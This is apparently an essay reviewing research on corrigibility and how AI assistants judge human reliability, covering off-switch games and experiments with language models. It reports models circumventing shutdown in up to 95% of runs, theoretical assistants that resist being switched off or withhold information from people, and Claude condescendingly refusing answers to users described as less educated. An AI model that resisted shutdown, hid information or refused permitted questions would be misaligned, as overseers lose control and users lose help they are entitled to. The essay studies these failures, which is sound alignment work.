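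Giving a person more information can mean the best assistant asks them less often, although in the simpler game a better judge always deserved more deference. In another version of the example, the operating system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the person sees only the first digit, the best assistant always asks before running code, for an average payoff of 1. If they see the full number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 1.33. The person can now tell when the other type would be harmful, as long as they know which type they are judging. They know because the assistant asks only about that type.

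Garber and colleagues construct games with limited communication in which letting the assistant send one more message changes its best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting. The person learns something both from the message and from being asked, and the extra message can make new combinations of the two worthwhile, including some in which the assistant usually acts alone. Restricting what the person can say may also make the assistant wait less.

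Many people wouldn't infer anything from being asked. Garber and colleagues find that giving more information to someone who ignores this signal can still make the best assistant wait less. The extra information can even lower the payoff, in which case the assistant has a reason to withhold information from that person.

All these examples involve a single decision, and asking the person a question carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues don't know how often similar cases arise in practice. An assistant that avoids shutdown in these examples is, by construction, maximizing the person's payoff. But they warn that a payoff function may leave out things people care about, so the strategy that maximizes it may not be welcome. The assistant also has to know that the person lacks the relevant information. If it wrongly assumed this, it could run the code despite a well-founded objection. Telling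 the person what type of code it was would have been useful whether or not the assumption was right.

### Learning first, then deciding whether to ask

In the off-switch game, the assistant's uncertainty is given at the outset. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the person first tells the assistant some of their choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The assistant estimates the person's tastes from these choices, then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or let the person choose. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant has a reason to let them choose only if it is still uncertain about their tastes.

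They ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant saw 30 noisy choices. Assistants using any of three methods that tracked uncertainty sometimes left the decision to the person. An assistant that settled on a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never did. If asking has any downside, an assistant without uncertainty won't ask even a perfectly rational person. A designer who carefully estimates how reliable people are could therefore waste the effort by building an assistant that can't represent its own uncertainty.

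Benavoli and colleagues also criticize Wängberg and colleagues for treating an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. This is a strange model of human error, but it does no harm in this game because a person with only two options who fails to choose the better one has chosen the worse. It would be a poor model of someone choosing among ten recipes.

People may also look unreliable because they had no way to say that they couldn't choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who have to pick one of two options they can't compare. Someone torn between a job near their parents and a more interesting one far away might pick differently on different days. An assistant that assumes everyone can rank all their options will mistake these reversals for errors and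 become less willing to defer. The same can happen when developers make annotators pick the better of two chatbot answers. Letting people say they can't compare the options would keep the assistant from underestimating their reliability in this way.

### Obeying whatever the assistant thinks of the person

The same paper proposes giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over everything else. The assistant would first compare its options by whether they obey the instruction, and consider their other merits only to break ties. If obedience had a large but finite value, a valuable enough task could outweigh it. Strict priority makes the assistant corrigible, and its estimates of p and q no longer matter once the person has pressed the switch.

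This protects a good judge from an assistant that underestimates them, but it gives the toddler the same power. It may also make the assistant less useful. Thorstad argues that existing methods for making AI systems accept shutdown reduce performance considerably. A designer could limit strict priority to authorized adults or to situations where stopping is safe. The assistant would then need to recognize those people and situations, which should usually be easier than judging whether each refusal is wise.

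The assistant in the off-switch game maximizes expected value, but Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all since superseded, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4.

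In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. Confusion about conflicting instructions seems to explain the earlier resistance better than a low estimate of the person's reliability. If so, clearer instructions would improve these models' compliance more than a better estimate of human reliability would.

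## Obeying orders with an imperfect model

The off-switch game ends after one decision. An assistant that works for someone every day can use earlier orders to judge whether the latest is a mistake. Milli and colleagues study this with the model behind Theorem 5, in which the assistant uses a person's orders to infer how much weight the person gives to each feature of an action. In each round, the assistant carries out either the ordered action or a different one.

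Milli and colleagues define an assistant's *autonomy advantage* as how much more reward it earns on average than an assistant that obeys every order. If the advantage is negative, the assistant would have done better to obey.

### What an assistant can gain by disobeying

If the assistant's prior and human model are correct, and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward, its autonomy advantage is never negative. Obeying is always an option, so the assistant disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward given all the orders so far, including the latest. If the person is perfectly rational, the assistant always obeys, because the ordered action is best under every set of weights it still considers possible.

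The gain comes from overruling mistakes, so it is largest for people who make many of them. But their orders also reveal less about what they want. Suppose a person chooses between the same two actions again and again, one worth 1 and the other 0, and the assistant starts with even odds on which is which:

| Person's rationality level | Average number of orders until the assistant is 95% sure | Gain per order once it knows the better action |
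|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 1 | 0.007 |
| β = 1 | 6 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.2 | 136 | 0.45 |

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the advantage grew more slowly for more erratic people but ended up larger. The last column is also the share of orders the assistant will eventually refuse. It would refuse 45% of orders from someone with β = 0.2, and every refusal would be in that person's interest.

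An assistant that has just met someone should probably give them the benefit of the doubt. Milli and colleagues prove that an assistant using a maximum-likelihood estimate follows the first order it receives if any weights would make that action the best. A Bayesian assistant may refuse even a first order if its prior favors a different action. Milli and colleagues therefore see some merit in the maximum-likelihood assistant, which also acts the same however rational it assumes the person to be. The Bayesian assistant still does better when its model is right.

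### When the model leaves something out

These results assume that the assistant knows every feature the person cares about. Suppose an assistant makes coffee in cups of 200, 300 and 500 millilitres, and size is the only feature in its model. The person wants a medium and orders one every day. In this model, value either rises or falls steadily with size, so a medium can never be the best of the three. The medium is smaller than the average of the three sizes, 333 millilitres, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is that the person mildly prefers smaller cups, and the assistant serves them a small.

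According to this estimate, the person wants a small but orders one only 44% of the time, and orders a medium by mistake 35% of the time. The person has never changed their order, but looks highly erratic to the assistant because it can explain a wish outside its model only as a mistake. A thousand more orders for a medium would not change the estimate. By Theorem 5, the assistant would serve the same coffee even if it assumed the person was more reliable. An assistant that obeyed the orders would serve the right coffee every day.

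In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a person with β = 0.5 chose among ten actions with ten relevant features. An assistant missing some of those features disobeyed more than it would have with the full set, and could do worse than blind obedience. An assistant with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct set, but it still did better than blind obedience, and its advantage eventually reached the maximum.

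Extra features make an assistant more obedient because they give it more ways to explain an order as something the person wants. If the coffee assistant also recorded how far each cup is from 300 millilitres, it could learn that the person likes a medium. If it also recorded the colour of the cup, and the person ordered a large red cup by accident, it might at first conclude that they like red and serve the cup. It would learn from later orders that colour doesn't matter. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

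They also propose a check for missing features. The assistant obeys its first ten orders and, for each, works out whether it would have followed that order if it had seen only that one. A maximum-likelihood assistant with a complete set of features nearly always would. If the assistant often would not have followed the orders, it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. The coffee assistant would fail the check on all ten orders, so the person would keep getting a medium. In the simulations, the check increased the reward of assistants with missing features and did no harm to the others.

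However, the check can miss a lot. Any choice among k + 1 actions can generally be justified by some weighting of k features. With ten actions, an assistant that knows nine of the ten relevant features will therefore pass every time. One missing feature should do less harm than several, but it could still be the one that matters most to the person.

### When the reward itself is wrong

A stop button is mainly useful when something has gone wrong with the assistant, which is when a theorem that assumes correct beliefs no longer applies. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this point with a programming error. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.)

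In Carey's example, an assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, while the assistant considers both equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign in place of the minus, and the assistant doesn't know this can happen.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
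| Risky action, value with the sign error | 2 | 54 |

The error makes the risky action look better whatever θ is. If the person orders the safe action, the faulty assistant can only treat the order as a slip, so it learns nothing from it and takes the risky action. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and θ is 1, the risky action loses 50. Even if the person always gives the right order, the average outcome is −1.05, compared with 1.5 for blind obedience.

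Suppose the person can also tell the assistant to stop partway through the risky action, which would make the outcome 0. If the code forces the assistant to stop when told, the person can order the safe action and stop the assistant if it does anything else. This gives 1 when the code is correct and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.9. The option to say stop doesn't help if the assistant decides for itself whether to stop, because the faulty one expects at least 2 from carrying on.

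But the faulty assistant knows that its code will force it to stop, so it will take the risky action by another route if it can find one where the person has no chance to stop it. Carey considers offering it a large reward for stopping, but then a correctly programmed assistant also stops and gets nothing useful done. Another possibility is to compensate the assistant for exactly what it expects to lose by stopping. It then stays within reach of the button if the other route is slightly worse, but not if that route is slightly better, for example because the assistant can use the button's parts for something else.

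Milli and colleagues' check would not catch every error of this kind. Carey describes an assistant that can't tell a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it acts on its own. During the trial period the person orders the good action every time, and the assistant predicts this perfectly because it has only one label for both. It passes the check and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action was to shut down, the assistant would not shut down after the trial.

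Carey chose numbers that make a single typing error disastrous, and programmers would probably catch many errors as crude as a reversed sign. But a wrong prior, or any other confident mistake about what is valuable, can have the same result. Carey therefore recommends a separate shutdown mechanism, small enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The assistant should also have a slight incentive to keep that mechanism working.

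### When there is nothing left to learn

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty about people's wishes would make an AI system accept correction. They imagine programmers who instruct a system to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by turning it off, because it is not uncertain about the rule that led it to drugs.

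Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote that paper, defends a more general version of the objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. Suppose an assistant thinks two goals are equally likely to be the right one, and it can achieve either but not both. If it guesses, it expects to achieve 50% of what is possible. If people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves, it expects them to achieve 60%, so it prefers to let them. But it could stay on, use up 1% of the value finding out which goal is right, and achieve the other 99%. It would then have no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off from the start.

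This may do little harm if one of the two goals is right, but if neither is, the assistant becomes just as confident as it would be if one were. For example, after enough orders for a medium, a Bayesian version of the coffee assistant would become almost certain that the person wants a small.

Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley works on assistance games, debated the objection with Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In the essay's example, a system thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It asks for their favourite colour, then fills the universe with red paperclips. Russell replies that this could happen only if the designers gave every other possible wish a probability of zero, which they should never do. He says an assistant with a sensible prior would act cautiously and ask permission. It would announce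 even a plan to just watch, unless watching was guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answers that an assistant will stop asking once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth the trouble, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would by then have settled on something far from what they value. If someone did find a rule that worked, the assistant would need no correction, which is different from accepting correction.

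Russell also argues that a small error would be tolerable. If the assistant's final goal gives people 99.9% of what the right one would, they are still probably much better off than they would be on their own. He is right, but the 0.1% is a loss of value, and a small error in the human model can cause a much larger loss, as Skalse and Abate showed with a discount factor that was off by one percentage point. The essay concludes that the disagreement comes down to whether the assistant's model could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. The coffee assistant's model is wrong in this way because it lacks a single feature. Russell is right that a broader prior would fix that case, but designers would have to think of everything that might matter, including every way people's wishes affect what they do. For now, the objection is weaker where an assistant depends on people for information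 it can't easily get elsewhere.

Deference can also fail long before the assistant has learned everything. The essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and gives the assistant two actions. The assistant proposes one, and the person tells it to shut down. In a single round, it would lose nothing by complying. But if the other action is equally likely to gain or lose 1 in each round, staying on to ask about it is worth 49.5 on average. The assistant therefore stays on, does nothing in the first round, and asks in the second. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this. A rational person will then order a shutdown only if neither action is worth taking, so the assistant has no reason to stay on.

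In that example the assistant disobeys by pausing, but never takes the action the person rejected. The essay finds that most of the failures it considers are of this milder kind, and suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. However, the essay's assistants have correct beliefs about the reward, while Carey's faulty assistant does what the person told it not to do.

Designers could avoid relying on uncertainty by making deference a goal in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an assistant five goals: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Deference takes strict priority over the task, much as shutdown does in Benavoli and colleagues' proposal. If the assistant learns these goals slightly wrong, the probability that it acts without waiting, lies or does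 something irreversible is at most proportional to the error. The assistant no longer has to judge how reliable people are, but the proof that they benefit on average also assumes that they switch it off whenever they should expect its plan to do more harm than switching it off would.

### Taking apparent irrationality as a warning

The coffee assistant and Carey's faulty assistant both receive orders they can't explain, and both blame the person. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that also considers whether its own list of possible wishes is incomplete. The robot estimates β along with the person's wishes, instead of fixing β in advance. If β is low for every wish on the list, the robot takes this as a sign that the real one is missing.

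The coffee assistant could do the same. If it measured size in units of 100 millilitres and fixed the weight on size at 1 or −1, the best-fitting β for a person who always orders a medium would be only 0.23. Someone who always orders a small would get a very high β. A low β also means the robot learns little from what the person does.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list of possible wishes covered moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from the laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right wish with a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, β was low for every wish.

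The method had trouble with two other tasks. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately. A single demonstration could therefore look erratic even when the right wish was on the robot's list. All 12 demonstrations together did point to the right wish.

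Another 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. The robot compared each push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. If a push was much harder than necessary, the person was probably trying to change something else. When the relevant feature was missing, this robot had lower regret than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, their regret didn't detectably differ. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to the robot's behaviour (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted.

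Those ratings are consistent with a method that prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing without teaching it the right one. Whether this protects the person depends on what the robot does next. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask, or dismiss the correction and continue its planned task. Continuing is reasonable if the plan is harmless and someone has bumped into the arm by accident. But if the person is pushing a hot drink away from their lap and the robot has no concept of laps, dismissing the push means ignoring a person who has information the robot lacks.

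Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that, with their method, the robot also can't distinguish a wish missing from its list from a mistaken model of how the person acts. Someone with a tremor might get a low β for every wish, even if the right one is on the list, and the robot would then learn least from a person who may already struggle to be understood. Milli and colleagues recommend adding features, but the more wishes a robot can represent, the more likely a wrong one is to fit what the person did. The robot then needs more observations, and more varied ones, to detect that something is missing.

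Milli and colleagues' check uses much the same evidence, orders that no wish in the model can explain, but the robot then obeys. Obeying seems better when it is safe, and the robot can obey an order without learning much from it. For example, it could let the person push the cup away from their lap, leave its estimate of their wishes unchanged, and ask what it has overlooked.

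## What language models assume about people

The designers of the coffee assistant knew its human model because they wrote it. A language model's assumptions about people come from its training instead, so researchers have to work them out from what it predicts, infers and does.

### Predicting and interpreting choices

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested five models, all since superseded, on two tasks from psychology. In the first task, the models predicted which of two gambles a person would choose, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with people's real choices in 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

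The rational choice here was the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with what people chose. Results were similar when the models had to choose as if they were participants. When GPT-4o predicted monkeys' choices, it assumed less rationality, and its predictions came closer to what people do.

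Part of this gap arises because a model that reasoned first gave a single answer to each problem, while people were often divided. If 60% of people take a gamble and the model predicts that everyone will, it gets the majority choice right but has a squared error of 0.16. Reasoning increased the squared error in three of the four models tested with and without it, even though it improved the correlation with people's choices. But the predictions still followed expected value too closely when Liu and colleagues asked the models what share of people would choose each gamble, which allows for divided opinion.

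People can depart from expected value without making a mistake. Someone who takes $5 for certain over a 60% chance of $10 may dislike risk. An assistant that overlooks this will misjudge what the person wants, even if the person always chooses it.

The second task tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that a person liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at up to 0.95 with rankings from the noisily rational formula and Bayes' rule, and at 0.97 with the rankings of people who had done the same task. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, its correlation with people fell to 0.87 but remained higher than its correlation with any of the rational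 models.

People also tend to interpret others' choices as more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why a model's behaviour can seem lifelike even when it doesn't match what people do. The test couldn't show whether the models or the people were right about anyone's preferences, because it compared their rankings only with each other and with the formula. The researchers also didn't ask people to predict others' choices between gambles, so the models may be no worse than a typical person at that task.

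### Guessing what others will guess

Later models have played a game that depends on judging other people's reasoning. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to half the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random should choose about 25, someone who expects them to choose 25 should choose about 12, and so on down to 0. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play this and 15 other versions of the game 50 times each, and compared their numbers with those from earlier experiments on people.

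They conclude that the models tend to treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. That could still be an accurate view of the opponents, since human players may underestimate each other. If a player expects the other 17 to average m, their best choice is 17m/35, slightly less than half of m because their own number counts towards the average. When the target is two thirds of the average, it is 17m/26. Working backwards from the numbers chosen gives the average each player seems to have expected from the others:

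| Player | Half the average: number chosen | Expected from others | Two thirds: number chosen | Expected from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.1 | 56 | 36.7 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 42 | 22.0 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 40 | 22.2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 26 | 16.2 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 19 | 14.9 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |

The students actually chose 27 and 37 on average, so they had badly underestimated each other. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right about the students in the first game and overestimated them in the second. The two GPT models underestimated them in the first game and were nearly right in the second. Only Gemini and Llama clearly overestimated them in both.

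This calculation assumes that each player chose the best reply to what they expected others to choose. The prompt also described the models as having the same skills and education as their opponents, so a low number might reflect a failure to play a student rather than a high opinion of students.

The models adjusted their choices to the prompt's description of their opponents. When the target was half the average, Claude Sonnet 4 chose 5.4 on average against people with high scores on a test of cognitive reflection, and 21.0 against people with low scores. So a language model's assumptions about a person, unlike a fixed setting such as β̂, can change with a sentence about who that person is. This helps if the sentence is accurate and relevant.

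A developer might also use a model's own decisions as a stand-in for people's. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models playing participants in business experiments showed the same kinds of bias as people, but their decisions were closer to optimal on average. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering follow the axioms of rational choice more consistently than models that don't. The paper measures the models' own choices, not their predictions about people, but its results suggest that better reasoning could make a model a worse stand-in.

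### Students who know too much

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard students would find questions from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. They compared these estimates with difficulty ratings based on real students' results.

A correlation of 1 would mean that a model put the questions in exactly the right order of difficulty. The average was 0.28. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1, which scored 0.44. The more advanced models also rated the questions as too easy overall, so they overestimated the students. If every estimate is too optimistic by the same amount, a teacher can correct for this by subtracting that amount, but subtraction won't fix the order of the questions.

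Telling a model to think like a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects, but averaging the estimates across these prompts raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47. The models' own mistakes predicted what students find hard even less accurately than their estimates did.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports a similar error within a single problem. When models predicted whether a novice would get each step right, they consistently overestimated the novice. When they wrote out a novice's thoughts, those thoughts were too coherent and too focused on the solution, and giving the models more context made this worse.

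Simulated pupils, which developers use to train teachers and test tutoring systems, also tend to be too able. For example, a model playing a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column should answer 45 for 52 − 17, but it may give the correct answer, 35. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils in which human annotators had found at least one departure from what the pupil was supposed to know.

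In subtraction lessons, 67% of these departures involved knowledge or methods the pupils shouldn't have had, and 12% involved too much insight into their own thinking or learning when they should have stayed confused. In lessons on adding, the figures were 37% and 8%, so most departures there were of other kinds. Because Xu and colleagues selected conversations that contained errors, these percentages don't show how often simulated pupils are too able.

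They then took questions that had led a pupil to show too much ability and put them to several models again. GPT-5.3, which had played the original pupils in the subtraction lessons, departed from the pupil's assigned knowledge 62% of the time when it was given the question alone, and 88% when the original conversation came first. More capable models generally did better, but when GPT-5.5 reasoned at length, it did slightly better on single questions and worse in conversations. A developer who tests a simulated pupil one question at a time could therefore miss much of the problem.

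A model may be able to predict a weak pupil's mistakes but fail to make them when playing that pupil, so this failure doesn't show that it overestimates real pupils. In Teo and colleagues' test, most models acting as teachers made almost the opposite error, stepping in as if the student were going to fail. A tutor tested on simulated pupils who are too able could look better than it is, because they would recover from its bad explanations. *StudentSim* (2026) cites evidence that simulated students differ from real ones in how many problems they solve and the kinds of mistakes they make.

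### Explaining things to novices and experts

An assistant that explains something has to judge what the person already knows. *KnowSim* (2026) tests this in assistants including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, using simulated users who learn as the conversation goes on. With novices, 65% of the points the assistants explained were wasted, either because the user lacked earlier knowledge or because there was too much to take in. With advanced users, the main fault was repeating what they already knew, which accounted for 89%.

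One explanation is that the assistants write for a user with intermediate knowledge, and so overestimate novices and underestimate experts. But an assistant that explains too much to everyone would produce the same pattern without estimating what the user knows. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a better estimate of the user's knowledge won't help an assistant that doesn't act on it.

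The best assistant also depended on the user. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most but was also among the models that overloaded them most. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at choosing what to tell advanced users but ranked sixth for how much novices learned. The exact figures depend on how realistically the simulated users learn, which is a serious limitation because models have difficulty playing novices.

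Developers could look for the same errors in real conversations with a method from *Speaking the Right Language* (2025). It uses GPT-4 Turbo to rate a user's expertise twice on a five-point scale, once from the user's messages alone and once from the assistant's replies alone. If the replies seem written for an expert but the messages seem to come from a beginner, the assistant has probably overestimated the user. The method was designed for a sample of 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Because the same model makes both ratings, a mistake it makes about people in general could affect both and go unnoticed.

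### When a user seems less educated

An assistant may reasonably explain a fact differently to different people, but the fact should stay the same. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

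On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users whose biographies described them as less educated or as non-native English speakers than for users with no biography (p < 0.05). The models did better on the science questions, though Claude was again significantly less accurate for less educated users. Accuracy dropped most for users described as both less educated and non-native speakers.

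Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it said the question seemed to be beyond the user's life experience in their small village. Claude withheld answers on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy from some less educated foreign users, but answered the same questions correctly for other people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users and in fewer than 1% of those to highly educated ones.

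These refusals seem to show how underestimating someone can harm them. If the assistant suspects a person won't understand the answer, it can explain it more simply or ask what they already know. Withholding the answer leaves them no better informed, and they may have fewer other places to look.

The three models are old, and most of the biographies were artificial. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some were caricatures, and that people don't usually introduce themselves this way before asking a question. But they point out that an assistant with memory can build a similar description from earlier conversations, without the user choosing to provide it.

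### Agreeing with a user's mistake

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. It could come from overestimating how reliable the user is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the assistant is 80% sure of the first when the user insists on the second. If users are right 60% of the time in such cases, the assistant should still be 73% sure of the first answer. If it assumes they are right 90% of the time, its confidence falls to 31% and it switches to the user's answer.

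The assistant can also change its answer without overestimating the user. Suppose it correctly assumes that the user is right 60% of the time, and the user repeats the same objection four times. If the assistant treats each repetition as independent evidence, its confidence in its own answer falls to 44%. But repetition adds little evidence, as with the person who kept answering "money".

An assistant may agree with a user's objection because it overestimates people's reliability or because it aims to please. In the second case, it could remain 99% sure that the user is wrong and agree anyway. Attributing the same objection to an absent third person with the same expertise would help distinguish the two explanations. An assistant that overestimates people's reliability should give in to either person, while one that aims to please should give in mainly to the user. The result would also help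 developers choose a fix, since lowering the assistant's estimate of the user's reliability won't help if its training rewarded agreement.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't separate these causes, but too much trust in the user doesn't easily explain their results. The biographies didn't give the users' opinions about the questions, and the models did worst for the people they had least reason to consider reliable. An assistant that only weighed evidence would have given everyone the same answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that less expert raters may have preferred answers that confirmed their own beliefs. Training would then favour answers that look right to the rater, as it does when evaluators see only part of an AI system's work. Another possibility is that Claude was imitating the person in the biography instead of answering them, since some of its replies were in mock dialect.

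Sycophancy also complicates the evidence from simulated pupils. If a teacher hints that 45 is wrong and the pupil immediately answers 35, the model may have revealed its own knowledge, or it may have been agreeing with the teacher. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether the misconception remains stable during a conversation, which is stricter than testing whether a model can produce the wrong answer that fits the misconception. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model has to balance keeping the pupil's misconception against responding to the teacher. If a simulated pupil suddenly improves because the model is agreeing with the teacher, the improvement isn't evidence that the model assumes pupils are capable.

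### What developers ask their models to assume

Developers also publish rules on how much their models should trust a user's instructions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI advises the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate.

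The October 2026 Model Spec keeps instructions central but asks models to interpret more. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Instructions are usually the clearest signal of what a person values, but not the only one. A new subsection, described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

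The new text also limits what a model may do with that view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns equally against models that follow instructions only literally and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

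Under this policy, an assistant that doubts a person's judgement may change what it tells them, but the person still decides. The assistant in the off-switch game has no such rule and overrides the person whenever it considers itself the better judge. The policy limits deference, because users can direct the model only within boundaries set by OpenAI and the application's developer.

The update also trusts users to explicitly override the rule about controlling and reporting an action's side effects. That rule used to have the highest level of authority. The change is reasonable for users who know which side effects they are accepting, but riskier for those who don't. Mowshowitz regrets it, although he reports one assessment that it makes no practical difference. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

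According to Mowshowitz, the Model Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue. Emphasizing character presumably leaves more to the model's judgement of the person, so mistaken assumptions about people could matter more. Rules reduce the reliance on that judgement, but the model still has to decide whether an instruction is ambiguous or whether the user has overlooked something.

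A published policy also doesn't show how a model behaves. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully meet the updated Spec. One of the Spec's five values is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released before the update, fell well short of this when it gave Teo and colleagues' simulated student a lot of needless help.

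The guidance on context would be fairly easy to test. By Mowshowitz's summary, models should use what they know about a user without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. Researchers could repeat Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment on current models, replacing the biographies with remembered conversations, and check whether a user who once mentioned leaving school early still gets the right answer about nuclear power.

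## Rules for choosing under an uncertain human model

Even a careful designer will usually have several human models that fit the evidence. An assistant may do well if one model is right and badly if another is. Decision theory offers three main rules for choosing how to act in this case.

*Maximin* picks the option whose worst possible payoff is highest. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) uses losses instead of payoffs, so the rule becomes *minimax*, which makes the largest expected loss as small as possible. Wald proves that a minimax solution exists under fairly weak conditions, using theorems about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

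Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, extend the rule to someone who can't settle on one set of probabilities. If C is the set of probability distributions they consider possible, the value of an option f is its lowest expected utility under any of them:

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Their motivating example has two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. People offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a drawn ball would rather bet on urn A, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance in urn B. Maximin explains it if C includes mixes with mostly red balls and mixes with mostly black ones, since the worst-case chance of winning either bet on urn B is then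 below 50%.

*Minimax regret* comes from Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954. If I(f, i) is the payoff of option f in case i, its regret is

L(f, i) = max over g of I(g, i) − I(f, i)

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Savage calls regret "loss" because the word "regret" wrongly suggests that people will find out what they missed.

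*Averaging* weights an option's payoff under each human model by that model's probability, sums the results, and picks the option with the highest total. This is the usual Bayesian rule and, unlike the other two rules, it requires probabilities.

### One decision under three rules

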